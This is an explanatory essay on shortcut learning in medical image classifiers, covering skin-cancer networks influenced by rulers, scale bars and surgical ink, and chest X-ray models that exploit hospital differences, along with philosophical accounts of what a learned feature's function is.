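# What shortcut-learning image classifiers are for: intended and acquired function in skin-lesion, chest X-ray and wolf-or-husky models

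## What does it mean for a classifier to have learned the wrong feature?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns pictures to categories, such as "malignant" or "benign". Suppose a classifier built to detect skin cancer labels a photograph of a harmless mole "malignant" because there is a ruler beside the mole. In the pictures used to train it, rulers appeared more often next to cancers than next to harmless moles. The program can be described as having failed, because its designers built it to detect cancer and there was none. It can also be described as having worked, because its training rewarded answering "malignant" to rulers and there was a ruler in the picture. The two descriptions match on every physical fact about the program but differ on what its ruler-sensitive part is for.

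The example is simplified, and researchers have shown less about rulers in real skin-cancer classifiers than the popular story suggests, but the general pattern is well documented. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists things that have misled medical classifiers, including surgical skin markings in pictures of moles, chest drains and left-or-right markers in X-rays, and the make of the scanner in MRI. In each case there is a target, which the designers wanted the program to detect (such as melanoma or pneumonia), and a correlate, which accompanied the target in the training pictures but was not part of it.

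### How a classifier learns

Most current image classifiers are neural networks that learn from examples. Engineers label each picture with the answer the network should give. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives the standard example of pictures labelled "cat" or "non-cat", from which the network must learn a procedure that also works on pictures it hasn't processed before. The label is only a stand-in for the target. If a doctor misjudged a mole, its picture carries the wrong label, and the network learns from that mistake too.

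The network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer multiplies the pixel values by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer, and this continues until the last layer produces a score. An untrained network gives useless scores, and training improves them in small steps. For each picture, a formula called the loss function measures how far the score is from the label. With the most common formula, cross-entropy, the loss on a picture labelled "malignant" is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to "malignant". The loss is about 0.11 for a confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) and about 2.30 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.1). An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and gradient descent moves each weight a little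 in the direction that lowers it. The engineers repeat this over the whole collection of pictures, usually many times.

The loss compares the network's output only with a label, and nothing in the training procedure specifies what cancer is. Any change of weights that brings the output closer to the label counts as an improvement, whether it makes the network more sensitive to a ragged border or to a ruler. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which receives images and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird.

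As the weights change, states inside the network come to respond to particular patterns. Rothschild notes evidence that, in vision, these patterns range from edges and textures in the early layers to parts of objects in the later ones. A feature is an internal state that responds to a pattern in the picture and affects the output. Many papers also call the pattern itself a feature, which can cause confusion because a ruler has a function of its own, measuring, while the question here is about the internal state that responds to the ruler. The final layer, the readout, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to produce the classification. If a feature that responds to rulers has a positive weight for "malignant", a ruler in the picture raises that score.

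*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal states that carry information about something from states that the system uses, meaning that they have a causal effect further downstream. A network may contain a state that tracks rulers perfectly but has no effect on its answers. To show that a classifier relies on rulers, researchers therefore have to show both that it has a state that tracks them and that this state affects its answers.

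In 2017, Esteva and colleagues reported a skin-cancer network that identified malignant lesions as well as 21 dermatologists did. According to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, they started with a network already trained on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 everyday categories, and trained it further on 129,450 pictures of skin lesions. The network "generated its own diagnostic criteria", in the words of *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, rather than using signs of melanoma written down by its designers. Some of its features probably began as detectors of something in ordinary photographs, before it was trained on skin lesions, so the history of a single feature can include more than one stage of training.

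### What a good score can hide

Before relying on a network, engineers test it on pictures that were not used to train it. They often set these aside at random from the same collection as the training pictures, and this is called an internal test. An external test uses pictures from other sources. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe it as a test on people from a different location, time period or setting.

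Three measures recur in these tests, and a small invented example can explain them. A network scores nine moles between 0 and 1. The four malignant moles get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five benign ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A doctor who treats any score of 0.5 or more as an alarm catches three of the four cancers, so the sensitivity is 75%. She also correctly clears four of the five benign moles, so the specificity is 80%. If she lowers the threshold to 0.25, she catches all four cancers but clears only three benign moles, which raises sensitivity to 100% and lowers specificity to 60%. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision, since a missed melanoma usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

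The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant mole gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Four malignant and five benign moles make twenty pairs, and the malignant mole scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Van Calster and colleagues warn that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, because the measure does not account for how much harm different errors do.

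The AUC also doesn't show how the network arrived at its ranking. Suppose a program only checks for a ruler, scoring a picture 1 if it contains one and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that doctors at the hospital that supplied the pictures put a ruler beside 80% of malignant moles and 20% of benign ones. On an internal test, the program has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 80% and, if a tie counts as half, an AUC of 0.80. At a clinic where the photographer puts a ruler beside every mole, the program calls all of them malignant. Sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity drops to zero and, because every pair is a tie, the AUC drops to 0.5.

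The program is the same in both places. A larger internal test would not have exposed the shortcut, because more pictures from the first hospital would reflect the same habit with rulers. An external test might also have missed it if the other clinic shared that habit. A fall in the AUC at a new clinic does not prove that a shortcut is to blame, because the cameras, the patients, or the stage at which people come in with their moles may differ.

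### Shortcuts and intended solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of failure its present name. Researchers had already been studying versions of it under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. The paper includes a similar story about rats in a maze that appeared to tell colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

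Their definition is based on sorting decision rules, the relations between pictures and answers that networks learn. Most possible rules are useless. Some give the right answers on the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same sort, which is overfitting. Others also give the right answers on an internal test. These include the intended solution, which keeps working when the pictures change in ways that shouldn't matter, and shortcuts, which stop working.

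Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have passed the internal test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category.

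Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right feature, even though people expect such a network to use it. Which rule the network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned the position shortcut. The loss also matters, because training with cross-entropy tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A correlate can also predict the label better than the intended feature does on the training data. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks tend to learn the shortcut when the relevant signs are noisier than the irrelevant ones. For example, early melanomas vary in appearance much more than printed rulers, which look much the same in every photograph.

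Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the network's designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Waterbirds, for example, mostly appear against water, and a network that identifies them by the water is taking a shortcut if its designers wanted it to use the bird. If the designers had wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the same network would be using the relevant feature, and the bird's own characteristics would be the distraction.

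Some later authors define shortcuts by causation instead of intention. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a model takes a shortcut when it uses something that helps predict the training labels but has no causal connection with the task. This definition fits a hospital's marker on an X-ray. It fits less well the example in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), where the target is a collapsed lung and the correlate is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is there because the lung collapsed, so the two are closely causally related. The drain is a bad guide because patients who still need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet, which again raises the question of what the designers wanted the classifier for.

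Calling the ruler rule a shortcut means that it departs from what the designers intended. It doesn't follow that the ruler-sensitive feature is bad at its function, because that function might be to detect rulers rather than cancer, and the feature might do that well.

### Three notions of function

Philosophers have developed several accounts of what it means for something to have a function, mostly by thinking about organs and tools. Three are relevant to the ruler case.

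The selected-effect function of a thing, also called its etiological function, is the effect that explains why the thing was selected or retained. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump blood, because hearts are still around as a result of having done so in the ancestors of today's animals. The noise didn't help those ancestors survive, so it is a side effect. The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early formula, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces: the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Wright meant this to cover artifacts as well as organs. Most of his successors speak more narrowly of selection, though not always of natural selection. The 2022 revision of the same entry mentions proposals that learning, conditioning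 or the mere retention of some items over others can also create functions. It is disputed whether gradient descent can too.

A thing's intention-derived function is what its designers, deployers or users intend it to do. A can opener built on an entirely new principle is clearly for opening cans, even if it fails to open any and so has no history of success. According to Karen Neander, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view in its entry on artifacts, the designer need only believe or hope that the thing will have the desired effect and select it for that purpose. Users can also give a thing a function on the spot, as when a woman uses the heel of her shoe to hammer in a nail.

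The third notion, causal-role function, goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part's function in this sense is only what it now contributes to the behaviour of a larger system. When a stack of plates on a slab of tofu presses the water out, pressing is the plates' causal role, regardless of what the potter made them for.

The three notions of function differ in whether they allow for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its selected-effect function, which is why doctors call it diseased. The can opener that opens nothing has an intention-derived function and fails to perform it. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker holds that artifacts such as telephones are always subject to malfunction, because having an intended function is part of what makes them artifacts. By contrast, a thing has a causal role only if it is disposed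 to perform it, so plates too light to press out any water lack that role. Some defenders of causal-role accounts reply that biology can do without the concept of malfunction, and others that malfunction just means working in a statistically unusual way.

In the mole and ruler example, everyone can agree on the feature's causal role, because an experiment can show that it responds to rulers and raises the score for "malignant". But the causal role alone doesn't make the classifier's answer a failure or a success. Calling it either one depends on the feature's intended or acquired function, and those two may differ.

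### From function to content

The same disagreement arises over what the feature represents. A state's content is what it represents, and so the condition under which it is correct. A state can't simply represent whatever causes it, because then it could never be wrong. If a small fox at dusk caused Joan to believe there was a cat, her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would be true. Correlation alone doesn't settle content either. Baker and colleagues point out that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges also correlates with the boundaries of objects and with bits of texture. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which content depends on function, usually selected-effect function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) introduces the idea through a cat's whiskers. Cats have whiskers because whiskered cats reproduced more successfully, and a teleosemanticist explains in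 the same way why a cat has states that represent birds. Since a thing can fail to perform its function, a state can have a content and be mistaken. On this theory, the feature's response to the mole is an error if the feature's function is to detect cancer, and accurate if its function is to detect rulers.

### What could fix the function

Three things could determine what a feature in a trained network is for. One is the designers' intention. They wanted a cancer detector, and perhaps every part that contributes to the answer shares that purpose, as a spring in a watch does. But unlike a watchmaker, who chooses the spring, the designers never asked for a feature that responds to rulers and may not know it exists.

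Another candidate for what determines a feature's function is the loss, together with the labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the function of a configuration of weights in a language model depends on its role in minimising the loss during training, much as the function of an organ depends on what natural selection favoured it for. In the skin-cancer network, the loss is calculated from the labels, so the feature's function would be to help predict the label, which differs from detecting cancer because labels can be wrong.

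The remaining candidate for what determines the feature's function is the regularities in the training data. The feature influences the classifier's output because rulers appeared more often beside malignant moles than benign ones. If they had appeared equally often beside both, training with the same loss would have had no such basis for connecting rulers with "malignant". This suggests that the feature's function is to detect rulers.

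These candidates can lead to different judgments about the same picture. When a ruler appears beside a harmless mole that is correctly labelled, the ruler-sensitive feature succeeds as a ruler detector but fails both to do what the designers intended and to predict the label. If a doctor had wrongly labelled the mole malignant, the feature would predict the label correctly but still fail as a cancer detector.

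## Did skin-cancer classifiers learn to detect rulers?

People who built a skin-cancer classifier did report a problem with rulers, but their claim was much more modest than the popular version of the story. In that version, researchers built a program that matched dermatologists at spotting skin cancer, then found that it was only spotting rulers. Writers on AI use the story as a warning. Earlier writers made similar use of a less well-supported tale, about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks but had really learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of versions of the tank tale and concludes that it probably never happened.

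### Where the story comes from

*AI and the ruler* (Alex, 2023), a post on the blog Weird Universe, traces the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page comment in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. The comment responds to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of automated diagnosis and does not report an experiment. Narla and colleagues argue that training pictures must vary in camera angle, focus, lighting and so on, because otherwise an algorithm will base its decisions on how the pictures were taken. As an example, they write that their own algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They attribute this to their dataset, in which images with rulers were more likely to be malignant.

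The passage gives no figures, such as the number of pictures with rulers or how much a ruler raised the score. It also leaves out how the authors noticed the problem and the name of the algorithm. Three of the five authors had also worked on *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), the *Nature* paper that compared a network with 21 dermatologists, so that network is the obvious candidate.

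One of the three, the Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa, had already described the ruler problem in 2017, when he spoke to The Daily Beast about the *Nature* study. The article connects the problem with that study's network and its 129,000 training images. Novoa explained that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them, so a picture with a ruler in it was more likely to show a cancer, and the algorithm was more likely to classify it as one. He warned that the algorithm could easily diagnose cancer because of a stray ruler, but the article gives no example of a harmless mole being misdiagnosed this way. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the *Nature* paper does not mention rulers, and it is unclear how the group detected the problem or how they fixed it.

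Later retellings added details that the researchers did not report. Alex quotes one that says "saliency methods" showed that a ruler had the most influence on the model's output. A saliency method produces a map of the pixels that most affect a network's output. Neither Novoa's 2017 account nor the 2018 passage mentions such a method or ranks the ruler against anything else in the picture. Altmetric, which records online mentions of research papers, lists a post in which the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the ruler in the *Nature* paper the "classic medical neural net fake out". *Ruler* (2024), a doctor's blog post about a dinner with high-school students, says the network had become "a ruler detector" that labeled an image "cancer" whenever it contained a ruler.

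"More likely" is a much weaker claim than "whenever." A network can give a ruler some weight and still base most of its answer on the mole, and nothing Novoa or his co-authors reported rules that out.

### Would a perfect cancer detector do the same?

Even the modest version, that a classifier is more likely to call images with rulers malignant, is hard to interpret, because it can be true of a classifier that doesn't use rulers. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures with a ruler, 80 of them malignant, and 100 without, 20 of them malignant. A perfect cancer detector that ignores rulers will call 80% of the ruler pictures malignant and 20% of the others.

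Comparing only the harmless moles would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Dermatologists measure moles that worry them, usually because of a ragged border or uneven colour. Harmless moles with a ruler beside them will therefore look more like melanomas, on average, than those without one, so even a network that used only the mole's appearance would raise more false alarms for the moles with rulers.

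Narla and colleagues may well have had better evidence than they published. But to show that the ruler itself affects a network's output, someone has to test the network on images of the same mole with and without a ruler.

### The same moles with scale bars and ink

Winkler, Sies and colleagues at Heidelberg (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a network that the German company FotoFinder sells for recognising melanoma. They used dermoscopic pictures, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held close to the skin, of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers, producing six sets with bars and one without, or 910 pictures in all.

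Without a bar, the network caught 20 of the 23 melanomas and cleared 94 of the 107 harmless moles, a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced specificity to between 43.9% (47 harmless moles cleared) and zero. Sensitivity ranged from 87% to 95.7% and did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the bars had no effect on melanoma detection, because there were only 23 melanomas and the network already caught most of them.

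The group had run a similar test with surgical ink two years earlier. Surgeons mark spots for removal with gentian violet, a purple-blue dye. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without such markings. With the ink, the network wrongly flagged 58 harmless moles instead of 17, which cut its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. It also caught all 23 melanomas instead of 22. When the researchers cropped the pictures to focus on the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, or three false alarms, and the network still caught every melanoma. Heat maps of the pixels where a small change would most affect the score also highlighted the ink.

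Two photographs of the same lesion differ in small ways besides the ink, and these differences can change a classifier's answer. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks that performed on a par with dermatologists, then tested them on several photographs of the same lesion from the same clinic. In one collection, 24 of 79 lesions got conflicting answers. But this instability should produce errors in both directions, whereas the ink produced a net 41 extra false alarms. The scale-bar test avoids the problem because the researchers edited the picture digitally, leaving every pixel of the lesion unchanged except where a bar may have covered it.

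Removing the ink can't explain the whole rise in specificity from 45.8% to 97.2% after cropping. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, its level before anyone drew on the skin. Cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the frame and removes other surroundings, such as hair and neighbouring skin. Some of the improvement must come from one of these other changes.

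The ink lowered specificity by 38 percentage points, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. This is fairly close to what would have happened if the ink had added the same amount to every lesion's score. More harmless moles would have crossed the alarm threshold, but the order of the lesions, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed the same. The network could still tell most melanomas from most moles, and a doctor who knew that every picture contained ink could have recovered much of the lost specificity by raising the threshold. The network seems to have scored the lesion itself and then added something for the ink, rather than detecting ink instead of cancer.

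The damage from the scale bars varied more. Only two of the six lowered the AUC significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 in one case and to 0.520 in the other. At least two of the bars that caused many false alarms therefore did no significant harm to the ranking. The bar with an AUC of 0.520 left the ranking barely better than guessing, either because it overwhelmed the network's response to the mole or because it pushed all the scores so close together that they hardly differed. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7%, so even with the bar that reduced specificity to zero, the network missed at least one melanoma while flagging every harmless mole. This would not happen if a feature just added a fixed amount to the score whenever a ruler was present.

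At least one marketed classifier changed its answers in response to ink and some scale bars. Whatever inside the network reacts to these marks therefore helps cause its answers, but whether the network *learned* to detect them depends on what happened during training.

### What the training pictures contained

Moleanalyzer-pro had learned from more than 120,000 pictures by the time of the ink test and more than 150,000 by the scale-bar test. Neither study reports how many of them contained ink or a scale bar, or how these were divided between melanomas and harmless moles. The 2019 paper says only that a predominance of markings among the training melanomas "may have induced" the association, which is a reasonable guess but not one backed by a count.

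Public collections provide some indirect support. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released 25,331 dermoscopic pictures for a 2019 competition, and many researchers still train models on them. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes a method for identifying the shortcuts a network relies on, uses annotations of seven artefacts in this collection. The annotators marked a ruler in 260 pictures and a plaster in 184. The correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

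The correlation of 0.18 makes the link between rulers and melanoma look weaker than it is, because rulers are so rare. They appear in about 1% of the pictures, while melanomas make up nearly a fifth. Even if every ruler picture had shown a melanoma, the correlation would have been only about 0.22. If 0.18 is an ordinary correlation coefficient for the whole collection, more than four in five of the ruler pictures must show melanomas. A network trained on this collection could therefore use a ruler, when one appears, as excellent evidence of the label.

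The same rarity is evidence against the "ruler detector" of the retellings. If the annotations are anywhere near complete, a network that checked only for rulers would find none in about 99% of these pictures and would miss nearly all the melanomas. A network trained on ISIC 2019 could learn a ruler-sensitive feature, but it would contribute only a little to the network's classifications. A red colour in the picture is a stronger artefact in ISIC 2019 than rulers are, with a correlation of 0.22 with harmless moles. The Stanford network was trained on a different and larger collection, in which rulers may have been more common.

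Rulers are probably linked to melanoma because, as Novoa said, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. *CAMEO* (2026), a proposal for making skin classifiers fairer across skin tones, gives the same explanation. Ink could come to accompany cancer in a similar way. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for telling melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those that haven't. The study kept pictures with surgical markings, and the paper mentions a theoretical risk that the outlined melanomas were the thicker, more suspicious-looking ones.

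Rulers and ink are only part of what surrounds a lesion, and the rest may not all be mere correlates of the diagnosis. *CAMEO* treats the healthy skin around a lesion as having no diagnostic value, but *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* lists as a limitation that its close-ups showed too little of the surrounding skin to judge sun damage or other pigmented spots. A network that uses sun damage next to a mole might be doing what a good dermatologist does.

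### Artefacts in more recent work

Winkler's group tested versions of a product from 2018 and around 2020, so we can't infer from their figures how it would respond to a scale bar today. Researchers still regard rulers and ink as a problem. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) is about the image defects in the ISIC 2019 collection. According to *CAMEO*, networks trained on standard benchmarks routinely learn from the background, which a balanced internal test doesn't reveal but which shows up as uneven performance across skin tones, devices and clinics.

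*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method that matches a network's features with descriptions in words. For skin lesions, it uses descriptions of recognised medical signs, such as an irregular border, and a separate list of "spurious" ones, including visible rulers, measurement scale bars, purple skin markers, plasters and hair. The list shows what experts now think is worth checking for. A feature that matches "ruler visible" would need a further test to show that the network uses it.

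*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* includes an improved version of the scale-bar test. The researchers chose two rulers that appeared frequently in their training pictures, laid each over every test picture and measured how far the network's raw output moved. Since the network had seen these rulers in training, unfamiliarity couldn't explain its reaction. However, the researchers measured the absolute size of the change, ignoring whether the output moved towards melanoma or away from it. Their measure can show how sensitive a network is to rulers, but not whether rulers make it more likely to predict melanoma.

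The clearest demonstrations come from artefacts that researchers plant themselves. *ICON decomposition* added two artificial artefacts to ISIC pictures, a timestamp and a simulated microscope-lens effect. The researchers then trained networks on these pictures, starting from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. How much the networks relied on the planted artefact depended on a setting that the researchers varied. This confirms that ordinary training on skin pictures can produce such a shortcut. It is less informative about the best current models, since the researchers used VGG-16, a design from 2014, and it doesn't establish how much a network would rely on the 260 real rulers.

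General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, need separate tests because they learn from much larger and more varied collections than ISIC. Such a model may associate rulers with malignancy less strongly because its training included rulers in kitchens and workshops, or it may have learned the same association from medical photographs on the internet. A result for a network trained only on skin lesions doesn't show which is true.

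### Why might ink or a ruler raise the score?

The 2019 paper suggests that the classifier learned a shortcut. Ink was more common beside melanomas in the training pictures, so any change of weights that made ink count towards "melanoma" brought the output closer to the labels. Both ink and scale bars caused false alarms, which fits this explanation. The pattern in the public data also fits, at least for rulers.

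But the errors would go in the same direction if the network were mistaking the ink for a real sign of melanoma. One such sign is a blue-white veil, a hazy blue area over part of a lesion, and gentian violet is a purple-blue dye. Another is dark lines running outwards at the edge of a lesion, and the tick marks on a scale bar are also dark lines. A feature that acquired its weight by detecting a real sign of cancer might respond to ink or tick marks by accident, even if no training picture contained either.

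The feature's function depends on which response training rewarded. A feature that responds to ink beside a harmless mole is doing what it was rewarded for if training rewarded the network for responding to ink. If training instead rewarded the network for responding to blue-white veils, the same response is a mistake even by the standard used in training.

The resemblance explanation fits ink better than scale bars. It can account for why only four of the six bars did serious damage, because some bars may look more like streaks than others. The shortcut explanation can too, if the training pictures contained some manufacturers' bars more often than others. Neither of Winkler's experiments included a comparison that would distinguish the two explanations, such as a patch of the same purple in a shape that no surgeon would draw.

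Another possibility is that the network was reacting to something unfamiliar. Young and colleagues trained a network only on melanomas and harmless moles, then tested it on two other kinds of lesion, actinic keratoses and seborrheic keratoses. Its confidence that these were melanomas was similar to its confidence for real melanomas. A network with only two possible answers must choose one even for an unfamiliar picture, so it could label a picture with a scale bar as melanoma simply because the scale bar is unfamiliar. This explanation is weaker for ink if, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* maintains, the existing training collections already include pictures with purple markings.

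That essay also questions whether using purple ink would be a defect, even if the network has learned to do it. Ink is a sign that a doctor was worried about the lesion, and that worry is useful evidence. If surgeons keep marking suspicious lesions and dermatologists keep measuring them, a network that uses these cues may do better in a real clinic. Winkler's group put ink around every lesion, including many that no surgeon would have marked, so a clinic would see a different false-alarm rate.

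The objection is good with regard to accuracy but less convincing with regard to usefulness. A doctor consults the device for a second opinion on the mole, and if the device raises its score because she has already circled the mole, the score partly repeats her own opinion.

The evidence on why any of these features developed is incomplete in a different way for each classifier. Novoa and his colleagues reported that rulers accompanied cancer in the Stanford training pictures, but they did not report how a ruler affected the network's answers. Winkler's group measured how ink and scale bars affected Moleanalyzer-pro's answers, but gave no count of either in its training pictures. Showing that a correlation in the training pictures produced the feature would require both pieces of evidence for the same network, and preferably a second network trained without the correlation. Whoever holds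 Moleanalyzer-pro's training pictures could provide the missing count by noting which melanomas and which harmless moles have ink or a scale bar.

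## Did chest X-ray models learn the hospital instead of the disease?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, then altered those rates and trained again. This came much closer to comparing networks trained with and without the suspected correlate than the studies of rulers and ink, which made no such comparison.

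A study of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays found good evidence that they used differences between hospitals. The same networks also ranked patients within a single hospital by likelihood of pneumonia well above chance. The study's famous picture of a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray comes from a separate network, which the researchers had trained to name the hospital. Popular accounts instead say that the pneumonia network used the marker to work out which hospital had taken the X-ray.

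### Three hospital systems and one diagnosis

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

This gap partly reflects which patients each hospital X-rays. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which technicians wheel to the bedside of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. All of the Indiana images came from outpatients.

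The researchers copied the design of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for an external test. The AUCs were:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
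| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana (0.815) than on patients from Mount Sinai (0.805) or NIH (0.733), which supplied its training images. It also scored higher in Indiana than either network trained at one hospital, although the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). Retellings of the study usually quote the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which makes it sound as if the network fails outside its training hospitals. But 0.931 is the figure that needs explaining, because it is the score for both hospitals' patients pooled together and is higher than the score for either group alone.

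### Ranking patients by hospital alone

A network can have a higher AUC on pooled data from two hospitals than on data from either hospital alone, because many of the pairs compared in the pooled data contain one patient from each hospital.

Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Let *p* be the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* the share of negative images that do. In a random pair, the program ranks the two correctly if the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). If both come from the same hospital, they tie, which has probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and counts as half. Adding these gives

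AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2.

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. If pneumonia was as common in the test images as in the whole dataset, about 2,872 of the positives came from Mount Sinai and 266 from NIH, so Mount Sinai's share of the positives, *p*, is about 0.915. The negatives number about 5,516 and 21,796, so its share of the negatives, *q*, is about 0.202. Scoring each image by its hospital alone then gives an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.202)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues did this with the actual images and got 0.861, which is higher than either single-hospital network achieved on its own hospital's patients.

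The same arithmetic can account for the network's pooled AUC of 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. Another 18.5% of pairs fall within Mount Sinai, and 6.8% within NIH. If a program ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked the patients within each hospital as well as the network did, its AUC would be about 0.73 + (0.185 × 0.805) + (0.068 × 0.733), or 0.93. The network's pooled score is almost what we would expect if it sorted patients by hospital first and by signs of pneumonia second.

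This doesn't yet prove that the network learned to sort by hospital because training rewarded it. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also did better on the pooled set (0.862) than on either hospital's patients alone. Its training included no NIH images, so it could not have rewarded telling the two hospitals apart. Mount Sinai's patients were generally sicker. For example, 46.1% of their X-rays were labeled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 11.9% at NIH. A network that responds to signs of serious illness would tend to give Mount Sinai's patients higher scores, whichever hospital's images it was trained on.

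### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers built five new collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, but its distribution between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each collection, then tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The second column below gives the AUC, calculated with the formula above, of a program that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

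| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC (calculated) | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test when pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, but when pneumonia was concentrated at one hospital, its internal score rose and its Indiana score fell.

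In the experiment in the bottom row, the researchers concentrated the pneumonia cases at NIH, whose patients were healthier overall. A network that merely responded to serious illness would therefore have ranked many patients incorrectly, yet the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849. The best explanation is that the network learned to use the look of an NIH image as a sign of pneumonia. Since the design, the loss and the number of patients stayed the same, the experiment is also evidence about what training selected the network's features for.

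The Indiana results are less secure because only 39 of the 3,807 images were positive. The score of 0.641 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, and the score of 0.732 has one of 0.645 to 0.819. Zech and colleagues compared each network's performance in Indiana with its performance on its internal test, and the four trained on unbalanced collections did worse in Indiana. They did not report testing whether those four did worse in Indiana than the network trained on a balanced collection. It is well established that the networks used the hospital as a cue when it helped, but less certain how much this harmed their performance elsewhere.

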